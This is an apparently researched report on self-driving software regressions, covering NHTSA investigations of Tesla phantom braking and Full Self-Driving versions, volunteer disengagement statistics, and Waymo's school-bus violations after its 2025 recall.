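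To separate the effect of radar from these other factors, investigators would need the number of false slowdowns per mile driven with the system on, for each software version, in cars with and without working radar. NHTSA asked for much of this data. In 2022, it requested each car's mileage with the system engaged and the software version at each incident. In its May 2024 *Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, NHTSA (2024) asked for the release date and expected effect of every version, along with a chart of how many cars had received each one. It added cars from 2023 and 2024 as a comparison group, but Tesla had already dropped radar by then, so they provided no comparison with driving with radar. NHTSA also asked how hard the cars had braked in 148 video clips that a Tesla investigation had classed as false slowdowns.

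In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret "in perpetuity", arguing that they would help competitors. Outsiders therefore have only NHTSA's one-sentence summary of the most useful evidence. NHTSA wrote that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

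Removing radar probably contributed to phantom braking, but the public evidence is not enough to determine how much, or to separate its effect from that of other changes in the same software. Many drivers described phantom braking on sunny roads with shadows across them, where a camera could plausibly mistake a shadow for an obstacle and radar would not. Electrek also reported that owners of older cars noticed more phantom braking after the camera-only software update of May 2021.

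NHTSA closed PE22-002, its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas, on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, without requiring any action from Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the decision three days later. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency identified no collisions in nearly 26,000 incidents, which is good evidence that the danger was low. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have contributed to the decline, but owners also get used to a fault and stop reporting it. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

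NHTSA is still investigating another possible consequence of removing radar, that cars fail to react to real obstacles. According to Just Auto, when Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software to detect when their view was poor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, concerns whether Full Self-Driving fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver in time. The case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek reported that NHTSA also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek inferred that Tesla knew radar would have helped, but the title is weak evidence for that, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published the document. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of its answers.

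### Rollback and prevention

Tesla could respond to version 10.3 so quickly because the fault was frequent and obvious. If 11,700 cars each drive 30 miles a day on a new release, they cover about 350,000 miles a day. A fault that causes false braking once every 10,000 miles would appear about 35 times on the first day. A fault that causes a serious crash once every 10 million miles would take about a month to appear once, and by then the company may have sent the release to far more cars. Rollback is therefore much less useful against rare, fatal faults than against frequent ones that annoy many drivers.

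A rollback also requires a safe earlier version. Tesla could restore an earlier version after the 10.3 release, but software could not add radar to cars built without it. In cars where Tesla switched off emergency braking to stop the false alarms, drivers temporarily lost protection against real collisions. The 17 cars that had still not received the correction on 29 October may have lacked that protection for longer.

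Teslas that braked for no reason put the drivers behind them at risk of a collision, and those drivers, unlike Tesla's customers, had not joined the early-access programme. Releasing the update to fewer cars would have exposed fewer of them. But Tesla might then have missed the fault if it had relied on complaints, because at October's reporting rate a first batch of 300 cars would have produced about one complaint. Checking driving logs automatically for a jump in emergency braking would have worked better.

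Tesla could have found the fault before any customer did by starting test drives from every parked mode or by leaving employees' cars in Sentry Mode overnight. Catching the rolling stop required comparing the planned behaviour with traffic law. For phantom braking, Tesla could have run the old and new systems on the same road recordings and counted the unnecessary slowdowns.

Tesla may already track regressions internally. According to Electrek, NHTSA's July 2026 letter asks about the company's use of "regressions" as a performance measure. If Tesla recorded them by release, its answer could show how many faults its engineers caught before release and how many reached customers.

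## How Tesla Full Self-Driving changes from version to version

Tesla has released four major versions of Full Self-Driving since early 2024. The first three each seem to have driven better on average than the version before, and the fourth is too new to judge. Some updates also introduced new faults or brought back old ones. Tesla does not publish results by version, so outsiders can only estimate the size of each gain from volunteers' driving logs, a few road tests, Tesla's fleet-wide crash rates and federal incident lists.

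### Versions 12 to 15

In version 12, which reached most customers in spring 2024, a neural network trained on recorded driving took over most of the choices about what the car does. In earlier versions, programmers wrote much of the code that made those choices, and neural networks were used mainly to recognise the car's surroundings. Tesla changed the highway software later, partway through version 12.5 (Fortune, 2025).

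Engineers could once edit the rule for a four-way stop, but now they usually have to retrain the network, which risks changing other behaviour.

Version 13 followed at the end of 2024 and could start from a parking space, reverse, and park at the destination. Tesla had promised five to six times as many miles between necessary interventions as with version 12.5. In January 2025 Musk praised figures from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives. Version 13 averaged 724 highway miles per critical disengagement in those figures, up from 85 for version 12.5. Three weeks later, with almost twice as many miles logged, the highway average had fallen to 624. Across all roads, Electrek (2025) calculated 489 miles per critical disengagement for version 13, about 2.7 times as many as the 183 for version 12.5.

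Version 14 arrived in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* describes owners' reports of cars pulling over for no apparent reason, perhaps because the software mistook another car's turn signal for emergency lights. Other owners reported "brake stabbing", in which the car hesitates and repeatedly applies and releases the brakes. These look like regressions, since owners noticed them soon after the update, but nobody has published a comparison with version 13 on the same roads. Version 14 also brought back "Mad Max", a speed profile that can take the car well over the limit. Tesla intended this behaviour, as it had intended the rolling stop.

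The best-documented regression in this period came in version 14.3.2. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth found that the share of drives without any disengagement fell from 83 per cent in version 14.2 to 64.5 per cent in version 14.3, and traced the drop to version 14.3.2. Owners reported phantom braking, navigation failures and hesitation at crosswalks. The share of drives without a critical disengagement stayed at about 99 per cent, so the build seems to have been more annoying but not clearly more dangerous. Performance recovered in version 14.3.3.

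For version 14.3.2, Tesla rewrote the compiler, the program that turns a trained network into instructions for the car's computer. It also merged the main driving model with Summon, the feature that brings a parked car to its owner. A new compiler should leave the network's decisions unchanged, but small differences in timing or rounding can affect them. In version 10.3, uneven processing caused false braking. The merged model could equally have been the cause. In this build, Tesla also began recording drivers' reasons for disengaging, which could have made volunteers more likely to log minor takeovers. That might explain part of the drop, though probably not the complaints about braking.

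Late in version 14, owners were still complaining that their cars changed lanes at the last second and would not use the carpool lane. Musk said version 15 should fix both problems, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 gets release date from Elon Musk* (2026), from the Tesla news site Teslarati.

Tesla began releasing version 15 to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026. It has a new vision encoder, which turns camera images into a form the rest of the network can use. Tesla credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in "the critical intervention rate". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) pointed out that the company has not defined a critical intervention or explained what it is comparing. Musk has said that the new model has roughly ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, as the old one (techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with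 new Reality View*).

Other changes in version 15 could make driving safer or less safe. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better detection of signs, debris, chains and deep standing water, but also less strict driver monitoring in the faster speed profiles. Drivers who pay less attention take over less often, so this change could increase the miles between interventions even if the software drove no better. Customers can also now use the system with a rear bike rack, a condition in which earlier versions have little or no record.

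### What volunteers log

The FSD Community Tracker classes a disengagement as critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to keep the car from crashing, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Taking over because of a wrong lane or a clumsy merge is non-critical. The list of critical events also includes any "unsafe action", so one volunteer may log a late stop as critical while another lets the car finish braking and logs nothing.

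This table gives the tracker's figures at different dates. Dividing the miles by the rate gives the number of critical disengagements. Roth does not give mileages by version, so several counts are missing.

| Version | Miles logged | Miles per critical disengagement | Critical disengagements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3.6 | 24,000 | 181 | about 133 | Electrek |
| 12.5 | – | 273 | – | Roth |
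| 13, to February 2025 | nearly 16,000 | 489 | about 33 | Electrek |
| 13.2.9 | 40,000 | 395 | about 101 | Electrek (miles), Roth (rate) |
| 14.1.4, October 2025 | about 4,400 | 732 | 6 | Electrek |
| 14.1, all builds | – | 9,263 | – | Roth |
| 14.2 | – | 1,642 | – | Roth |
| 14.3 | – | 1,750 | – | Roth |

Figures for the same version can differ considerably. Electrek's average for version 12.5 was 183 miles, while Roth's later figure was 273. Roth's figure for version 13.2 was 444 miles across all its builds, a 1.6-fold improvement over version 12.5. This is well short of Electrek's 2.7-fold improvement and the five- or sixfold improvement Tesla promised.

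Where volunteers drive may affect the results as much as which version they use. Roth's figures by state include 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas and 345 in California. If volunteers drove half their miles in each state, the combined figure would be about 607. If they drove 90 per cent of their miles in Texas, it would be about 1,547, with no change to the software. Differences in the shares of city and highway driving can distort a comparison between versions in the same way.

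Versions 13 and 14 ran mainly on cars with Tesla's newer HW4 computer, while many cars on version 12 had the older HW3. Some of the apparent gain from version 12 to version 13 may therefore come from better cameras and a faster computer.

The volunteers are also self-selected, and they tend to be experienced and enthusiastic. Roth excluded anyone with fewer than 50 miles to test whether newcomers on a free trial had lowered the results for version 14.2. The share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by no more than half a percentage point. But a trial user could drive 50 miles in an afternoon, so the test does not rule out an effect of inexperience.

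Following the same people from one version to the next avoids some of these problems. Roth had usable results for 17 volunteers on both versions 13 and 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and it rose or held steady for 12 of the 17. This is modest evidence of a gain, and it may understate the gain because the sample excludes anyone who had no critical disengagement on version 14.

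### Comparing versions 13.2.9 and 14.1.4

In October 2025 the tracker's figure rose from 395 miles on version 13.2.9 to 732 miles on version 14.1.4, an apparent improvement of 85 per cent, but the new figure was based on only about six events. Electrek had expected 800 to 1,200 miles and was disappointed.

A Poisson interval shows how uncertain such a count is. It assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate, and gives the range of averages that could plausibly have produced the number observed. For six events, the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.2 to 13.1. For 101 events, it runs from 82.3 to 122.7. Dividing each version's miles by these limits gives:

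| Version | Miles | Events | Miles per event | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2.9 | 40,000 | 101 | about 395 | 326 to 486 |
| 14.1.4 | 4,392 | 6 | 732 | 336 to 1,995 |

The interval for version 14.1.4 contains almost all of the interval for version 13.2.9, but two versions can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct test is better. At version 13.2.9's rate, 4,392 miles would have produced about 11 critical disengagements. If the two versions were equally good, a result of six or fewer would still occur about 9 per cent of the time, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The data were consistent with anything from a slightly worse version to one about five times better, so they were also too limited to show that version 14.1.4 had failed to improve.

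Later figures are stronger evidence that version 14 improved on version 13. Volunteers using version 14.2 averaged 1,642 miles per critical disengagement. Even if they logged only 10,000 miles, they would have had about six critical disengagements, compared with about 25 at the rate of version 13.2.9. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the improvement is probably real, though some of it could come from different drivers and roads.

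Roth argues that version 14.1's figure of 9,263 miles came from a few unusually clean drives by early-access users, and that it fell to a realistic level as more people joined. A small sample alone does not explain the high figure very well, because if the true figure had been 1,642 miles all along, the chance of having at most one critical disengagement in 9,263 miles would be about 2 per cent. The early users probably drove easier routes or were slower to call a takeover critical.

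Inconsistent records are another possibility. Electrek's count in October already implied six critical disengagements on version 14. If all six stayed in the tally for version 14.1, volunteers would have needed to drive about 56,000 miles to average 9,263 miles per critical disengagement, far more than a few early drives would cover. Some events may have been reclassified or dropped.

Roth's error bar for version 14.1 is too narrow to be a reliable measure of uncertainty. He describes the interval as extremely wide, but the code for his chart sets it at 9,138 to 9,388 miles per critical disengagement. If disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, an interval that narrow would require about 21,000 of them over nearly 200 million miles, and the tracker had only hundreds of thousands of miles in 2025.

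The tracker's data could be used to test Tesla's claim for version 15 fairly soon. Over 40,000 miles, version 14.3's rate would produce about 23 critical disengagements, while a version 25 times better would produce about one. That difference should be detectable even with volunteers' biases. If the result were five or six, though, people could still dispute how much of the gain came from easier driving or less attentive drivers.

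### Road tests and Tesla's crash rates

In 2024 AMCI Testing, a vehicle-testing firm, drove more than 1,000 miles in Southern California on version 12.5. Its drivers intervened about once every 13 miles. In one case the car ran a red light at night, and in another it crossed a double yellow line on a blind curve. The tracker's rate of one critical disengagement every few hundred miles is compatible with this result because AMCI counted every intervention, not only critical ones. Electrek reported that volunteers using version 12.3.6 had disengaged for any reason about once every 28 miles.

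A professional test doesn't rely on enthusiastic owners, and its drivers can apply one standard throughout. But the testers choose the routes, perhaps to challenge the software, and customers may have a newer version by the time the results are published. Testers would have to drive the same routes with each release to detect a regression. AMCI's result is now mainly useful as a record of how version 12.5 drove.

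*Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (Tesla North, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Tesla counted 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles with Full Self-Driving engaged in North America, or one every 5.1 million miles. By October 2026 the figure was 6.0 million miles, about 18 per cent better. The margin of error with 715 collisions is about 7 per cent, so the improvement is probably more than chance. Tesla combined all the versions in use, so the figures don't show which version produced the improvement.

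Tesla collects these figures automatically and counts a crash if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the driver took over at the last moment, but not those where the driver took over earlier and still crashed. Drivers also prevent many crashes, so the crash rate reflects the software and the driver together. A version that made twice as many dangerous mistakes might have the same crash rate if drivers corrected almost all of them.

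Tesla's claim that the system is nine times safer than a human driver compares it with the average US driver, who Tesla estimates has one major collision every 660,164 miles. Teslas driven manually with active safety features on went 2.0 million miles per major collision, so the system's advantage over them was about threefold. A year earlier, Tesla had claimed a sevenfold advantage over the average driver. About a quarter of the increase since then came from Tesla lowering its estimate of how many miles the average driver travels per major collision.

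Tesla argues that the most direct comparison is within its own fleet, which is reasonable because the cars and the data collection are similar. But drivers choose when to engage Full Self-Driving, and they may do so more on easy roads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, partly addresses this by separating road types. Major collision rates with the system engaged were 40 to 69 per cent lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Within each road type, drivers may still have engaged it more in better weather or at quieter hours.

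The dashboard also covers more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries, with no collisions that Tesla attributed to the software. This is weak evidence about major collisions, because manually driven Teslas, at their American rate, would have a roughly 68 per cent chance of having none over that distance.

### The low-visibility investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE24-031 on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. In March 2026, with nine crashes on its list, the agency upgraded the case to EA26002, an engineering analysis of Tesla's poor-visibility warnings. In the crashes it reviewed, the software gave an alert only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

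Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash in the group of nine, which had happened on 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) does not name a Full Self-Driving version, and the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

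This makes it very hard to judge the fix. Tesla said in April 2025 that it could eliminate the effect of glare by "direct photon-counting", which means using the camera sensor's raw readings. A car that crashed in glare after that date might have had the new method, the older update or neither. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it listed six more recent incidents to examine, and it was already concerned about the updated system too. If some of those cars had the update, the incidents would be much better evidence about the fix than the original nine.

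Most of the evidence is not public. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

### The traffic-violation investigation

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25-012 on 7 October 2025 to examine traffic violations by cars with Full Self-Driving engaged. The initial 58 incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most incidents, the car ran a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic; in others, it went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Tesla had only just begun releasing version 14 to customers, so nearly all of the incidents must have involved earlier versions. They show that serious faults remained after Tesla moved to a learned driving model, but not whether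 version 13 had more or fewer of them than version 12.

In some of the red-light crashes, the car stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. These cars had probably recognised the signal, so their crashes may have a different cause from those in which the car never stopped. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. A fix specific to that intersection, such as a map change, might leave the same weakness elsewhere.

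The agency is also considering whether drivers had a fair chance to intervene. A driver can easily correct a car that drifts slowly towards a line, but even an attentive driver may react too late if a stationary car suddenly sets off through a red light.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. It did not publish the software versions, but *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2025) asked Tesla for the version and map data in use at each incident, and for monthly miles with the system engaged so investigators could calculate rates. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to supply the mileage. The case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, well past the agency's eight-month target.

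Incident lists like these have biases. Owners are more likely to complain when a fault is in the news. Manufacturers must report certain crashes under a federal rule, the Standing General Order, but Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. Tesla also submitted some reports late, many of them in a single batch, and blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of those delays in August 2025. Anyone who sorted these crashes by report date could mistake a late batch for a regression in the current version.

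Public reports do not always show which Tesla product was in use. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal US crashes, found in redacted federal records, that involved either Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance system. Police investigations are not always more informative. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, and the highway patrol had not released the software version.

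### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla began paid robotaxi rides in Austin on 22 June 2025, using a small number of Model Ys, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The cars used an unsupervised version of Full Self-Driving, but Tesla gave no specific details about it (Liberal.gr's *Τα ρομποταξί έχουν ήδη τραβήξει την προσοχή των ομοσπονδιακών ρυθμιστικών φορέων ασφαλείας*, based on a TechCrunch story). When NHTSA asked about the programme's safety, Tesla claimed its answers were confidential business information (Profit by Pakistan Today's *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (2025)).

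Videos from the robotaxis' first days showed them braking suddenly, going straight from a turning lane and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. NHTSA later found the last two faults in customers' cars too. The robotaxis and customers' cars may have shared a weakness, perhaps because Tesla developed both versions from the same model, but a few videos are not enough to establish that or to show which version was worse.

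On 3 September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, to its Austin service. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal vehicle standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit does not examine how well the software drives.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, has since said that the Cybercab and the Model Y robotaxis run the same software, and that customers would receive it as part of version 15. According to techAU, Tesla had been testing version 15 in its robotaxis for months. That testing would have taken place mostly within the areas where Tesla allows the robotaxis to operate. Customers will use the software on far more varied roads, though with a driver supervising.

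A petition that NHTSA received on 23 September 2026 may concern the same software. It alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened case DP26010 on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists one complaint and three social media reports, with no crashes or injuries, and does not identify a software version.

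Four reports are too few to estimate how often the cars speed, especially since the size of the fleet is unclear. NHTSA estimates 1,000 vehicles, but according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), this may be the number Tesla certified with Texas authorities, not the number in daily use. Independent counts in June found only a few dozen active cars. Tesla has more recently claimed 300 Cybercabs in Austin alone, according to IT之家's *特斯拉自动驾驶出租车因学区超速遭 NHTSA 调查，涉及约 1000 台车辆* (2026).

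Six weeks after NHTSA opened the case, Tesla announced that version 15 had "more natural speed handling in school zones". This change from version 14 may be a response to the alleged fault, or the robotaxis may already have had it when people filmed them. A car with more natural speed handling may also still break the speed limit, since many human drivers do so near schools. The driver of a customer's car can slow it down, but in a robotaxi the software alone sets the speed.

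NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. If it grants the petition, it will open a formal investigation and can ask Tesla which software each car was running.

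## Fixes after which the violations continued

Every Waymo car in the school bus recall had the corrected software by 17 November 2025, but by early December Austin's school district had recorded a later violation by a car with the fix. A much larger Tesla recall in December 2023 added driver-attention controls to Autopilot, but cars with the new controls still crashed. NHTSA opened a recall query in both cases.

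Violations can continue after a fix because the repair was incomplete, a different fault has the same outcome, or the repair created a new fault. Bus camera video shows a car passing an extended stop arm in all three cases, so to tell them apart, investigators need the car's record of what it detected and why it moved.

### Austin's count after the update

The district had counted 19 violations when Waymo finished the rollout. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the district had issued 20 citations by 5 December and that officials pointed to at least three incidents after the update. School Transportation News put the total at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gave 23 for about the same time.

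The cars committed five violations between 17 November and 14 January, but Austin had only about five weeks of school in that period because of Thanksgiving and the winter holiday. The rate was therefore about one violation a week, down from 1.6 a week between 19 August and 14 November, when the cars committed 19 in about 12 weeks. At the earlier rate, five weeks of school would have produced about eight violations on average, with about a 20 per cent probability of five or fewer by chance alone.

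The Austin numbers are therefore consistent with a moderate improvement or none. The improvement could also have been larger if Waymo had more cars in the city by January, since more cars would encounter more buses. The district wanted the violations to stop, but they clearly continued.

In January the district complained that violations had continued "even after the November software update and December software recall". The two were a single fix, because the recall only gave formal notice of the November update.

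In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, offered Waymo a parking lot and buses for testing. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh said his staff did everything Waymo asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told School Transportation News.

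Those violations don't show that the session was useless, because engineers would need time to train the software on the new recordings, test it and install it. A car that passed a bus a week later was probably running the same software as before. Waymo used seven different buses, which suggests that it wanted to know how well its cars recognised lights and stop arms of different designs. In November it had fixed a separate problem by changing what a car does after recognising them. A parking lot is a reasonable place to collect such images, but it can't reproduce a four-lane road at eight in the morning, with other cars blocking the view and driving past the bus.

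### The wrong answer on 12 January

The best-documented violation after the fix happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. The NTSB reconstructed it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. A Waymo Jaguar with nobody inside approached in the left eastbound lane.

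The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and before the answer came, a fourth car passed in the lane to its right. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently with human drivers, and none crashed.

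Waymo's November fix could not have prevented this. The new order of priority keeps a car stopped only if the software has established that the bus's signals are active. On East Oltorf Street, the software had stopped the car but apparently could not tell on its own whether the signals were active. The assistant's answer removed the reason to stay stopped, so the software could treat the bus like any other stopped vehicle and drive on without breaking the corrected rule.

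The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant was wrong. The video may have been poor or delayed, or the assistant may have been careless. The question's wording may also have contributed, because it combines two questions. An assistant could answer "No" because the vehicle doesn't look like a school bus or because its lights don't seem to be on, and the car would drive on either way.

The fix may have made this kind of error more common. Before November, a car that wrongly determined it was in the way would sometimes drive off without requesting help. A car that stays stopped has more time to request help and receive a wrong answer. There is no published evidence that this happened, but Waymo could check by comparing how often its cars requested help with school buses before and after the update.

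Better training for assistants would help, but a safer design would make a single wrong answer harmless. The software could keep the car stopped after a "No" while its own sensors still detected a flashing light or an extended arm, or it could send the question to a second assistant. A wrong "No" can send a car past children who are crossing, which is much worse than the minute of waiting that a wrong "Yes" usually causes. The main drawback is that a car might get stuck behind a broken-down bus with its lights on until somebody intervened.

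Almost six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus. School Bus Fleet later reported that a Senate investigation had raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

Remote assistance may not have caused every violation after the fix. The NTSB lists another violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but gives no cause, and nobody has published the causes of the December violations. The original fault may still have contributed to some of the December violations.

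The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, says the final report will probably take 12 to 24 months. The board can recommend that Waymo, other companies and regulators make changes, but it cannot require them to. Koopman argues that the report will still be valuable because it will make public some lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself.

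### Whether to keep the cars away from school buses

On 14 January, Austin's school district again asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students ride the buses. Atlanta's schools also asked the company not to offer rides at those times, according to Education Week. Wayne Sneed, the Austin district's police chief, told CNN that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating" there, according to Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses Isn't Working*.

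Koopman thinks a company should not decide this alone. A person who broke the school bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, he writes, but Waymo has faced no visible consequence from state regulators. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, where a company with repeated dangerous violations would have to stop operating or avoid the conditions in which they happen. By his count, Waymo's fixes had already failed twice, and he doesn't think regulators should wait for a robotaxi to kill a child while a company keeps trying to fix the problem.

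He also says Waymo could have taken less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to route its cars around the buses. As far as he knows, Waymo did neither.

Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. Peña, its chief safety officer, said the updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). Koopman estimates, from what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Peña was describing the cars after November, while Koopman was judging the whole record up to January. Both could be right if the November update was very effective, but Austin's count gives little support for that.

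Austin's citations allow a rough comparison between Waymo's cars and other drivers, but the result depends on how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses. Waymo's 24 violations are about one in 280 of the roughly 6,700 citations that the district mailed to all drivers. If Waymo's cars also made up one in 280 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, their violation rate was about the same as everyone else's, but if they made up only one in 2,800, it was ten times higher. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered.

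Even an accurate average wouldn't show how differently people and Waymo's cars repeat violations. Most people whom the district fines don't reoffend. Koopman gives a repeat rate of 2 per cent, and Hafezizadeh attributes a drop from at least 10,000 violations a year to a little over 7,000 to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo's cars all run more or less the same software, so a good fix can correct thousands of them in two weeks, but a bad one leaves the whole fleet prone to the same mistake. Because the cars share software, regulators couldn't simply apply the human points system to Waymo. A fleet that drives as much as a thousand people would collect points a thousand times as fast, even if it drove equally well. The limit would have to depend on miles driven or, better, on the number of encounters with buses.

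The strongest argument against a shutdown is that people who can't get a robotaxi will often travel in a human-driven car instead. Peña said that Waymo's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that advantage also holds near schools, taking the cars off the road for eight hours a day could cause more injuries than it prevents. But his figure covers pedestrians in general, and the software has a known weakness around stopped school buses.

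Routing the cars around buses would have kept most of the benefit and removed most of this risk. A complete shutdown is harder to justify on the public numbers, but Waymo's refusal would be easier to defend if it had adopted a milder limit instead. It did accept a milder limit for a different problem in May 2026, when it restricted freeway driving after cars had entered closed lanes.

### The recall query on Waymo's remedy

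A Waymo car passed another stopped Austin school bus on 25 March 2026. The NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Waymo said it cared deeply about road safety and would keep working with the district and the board.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its earlier evaluation. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It therefore leaves open the possibility that other faults caused the later violations.

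The public counts don't show that a majority of the violations came after the fix. Austin had 19 violations and Atlanta had six before the fix was complete, a total of 25, while Austin is known to have recorded only about six afterwards. If NHTSA included all 25, it must know of at least 26 later incidents, most of which the press has not reported. Those could have happened in other cities or been found by Waymo's own monitoring.

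NHTSA has kept the totals confidential. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, whose author read the filing, reports that it lists only eight citations from Austin's district. NHTSA may therefore have left out many of the 25. It may also have counted events that the district would not. In its December 2025 letter, the agency asked about cars that passed a bus while it was just starting to extend its stop arm, loading, or finishing its stop.

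The majority after the fix shows that the violations after November were more than a few isolated cases, but it doesn't mean that the cars got worse. Suppose they illegally passed 20 buses in the three school months before the fix and 30 in the eight school months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 40 per cent. The fleet may also have met more buses in 2026.

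Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times reported. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. If it is true, it is good evidence of progress in Austin, where cameras on the buses catch most offenders. Roughly 20 weeks of school passed between the March incident and Waymo's statement. At Austin's winter rate of one violation a week, the company would have expected about 20 citations in that time, and receiving none by chance would be very unlikely.

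The claim is weaker elsewhere. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing a robotaxi commit a violation, so a lack of citations there could mean that nobody was watching. A violation also doesn't always lead to a citation, as in Waymo's first known case in September 2025.

Waymo's reply is also weak evidence that the November fix worked. If violations continued until March and then stopped, later changes were probably much of the reason. Waymo has not publicly described those changes. They may have corrected a second fault, such as how the car handles an assistant's answer, or completed the original repair.

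NHTSA could decide that the recall's November remedy was inadequate even if the cars now behave well, and press for a new or wider recall. Waymo told reporters that it would answer the agency's questions and favoured further discussion of how recalls should work for self-driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*. The company has a reasonable point that a recall fits poorly with software it improves every few weeks. But if it can fix a second safety defect in an ordinary update without filing a report, the public has no way to learn that the first remedy fell short.

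### Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already raised the same problem with Tesla. Recall 23V-838, filed in December 2023, covered nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer, about two million cars. Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, and NHTSA believed its controls did too little to stop drivers from relying on it without paying attention.

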